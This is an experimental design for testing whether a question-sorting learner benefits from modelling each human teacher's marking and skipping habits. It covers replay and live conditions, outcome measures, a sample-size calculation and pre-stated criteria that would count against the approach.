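The plan below would test whether adding a teacher model improves the question sorter. It would use many more teachers than the sorter's original two. The numbers are illustrative.

The designer first builds the teacher model with data from 20 people and then freezes the method. Everyone who takes part after that is new to it. Each new teacher spends an hour on the same questions in the same order, and the designer replays the recording to five versions of the learner:

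| Version | How it interprets marks and skips |
|---|---|
| Literal | All marks count equally, and skips mean nothing |
| Average model | As the first 20 teachers typically meant them |
| Own model | According to this teacher's habits, estimated from her first 15 minutes |
| Exchanged model | According to another new teacher's habits |
| Wrong model | According to the reverse of her habits |

Every version trains on the whole hour, including the first 15 minutes, so they all have the same evidence. A teacher in a recording can't react to what the learner has understood, so the same people also teach three learners live for an hour each: the literal one, the one with their own model, and a literal one with a display that explains how it uses marks and skips. The order varies, and each session uses questions from a different course so that lessons don't carry over. Half the teachers are told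 only to sort the questions and the other half are told to teach the program, so each learner is tested with both kinds of teaching.

The designer measures three things:

- **Prediction:** the Brier score for whether the teacher will skip the next question.
- **Inference:** how often the learner is right about what a skip meant. After each session, the teacher goes back over 40 skipped questions and explains why she skipped them.
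- **Teaching:** the error rate on 2,000 new questions that other course staff have already sorted using the same category guide.

The test set has to be large because more teachers can't make up for a small one. With an error rate of 20%, the random choice of questions would typically shift the result by 2.8 percentage points with 200 questions, but by only 0.9 with 2,000.

For the number of teachers, suppose that a reduction in the error rate from 20% to 18% would justify the extra work, and that the difference between a teacher's two sessions varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs

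n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (5 / 2)² = 49 teachers.

If the standard deviation were 8 points, the study would need 126 teachers, so a pilot study should estimate the standard deviation first. By the same formula, a study with two teachers could reliably detect only a gain of about ten points or more. The formula is too optimistic for very small groups, so the gain would actually have to be larger.

Before collecting data, the designer should write down which results would count against the teacher model. The most direct evidence against it would be a live gain whose 95% interval lies entirely below two points, even if prediction and inference had both improved. With 49 teachers, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, so a true gain of zero would usually produce such an interval. If the literal learner with the clearer display did as well as the learner with the teacher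 model, the designer should prefer the display, which needs no data about the teacher.

If the wrong model did as well as the teacher's own in the replayed sessions, the gain would not come from information about her. If the average or exchanged model did as well, that would count only against fitting a model to each person, and the designer could keep a single model for everyone. An average gain could also hide serious failures, so the designer should limit those too, for instance by rejecting the model if its error rate is at least five points higher than the literal learner's for more than one teacher in ten.
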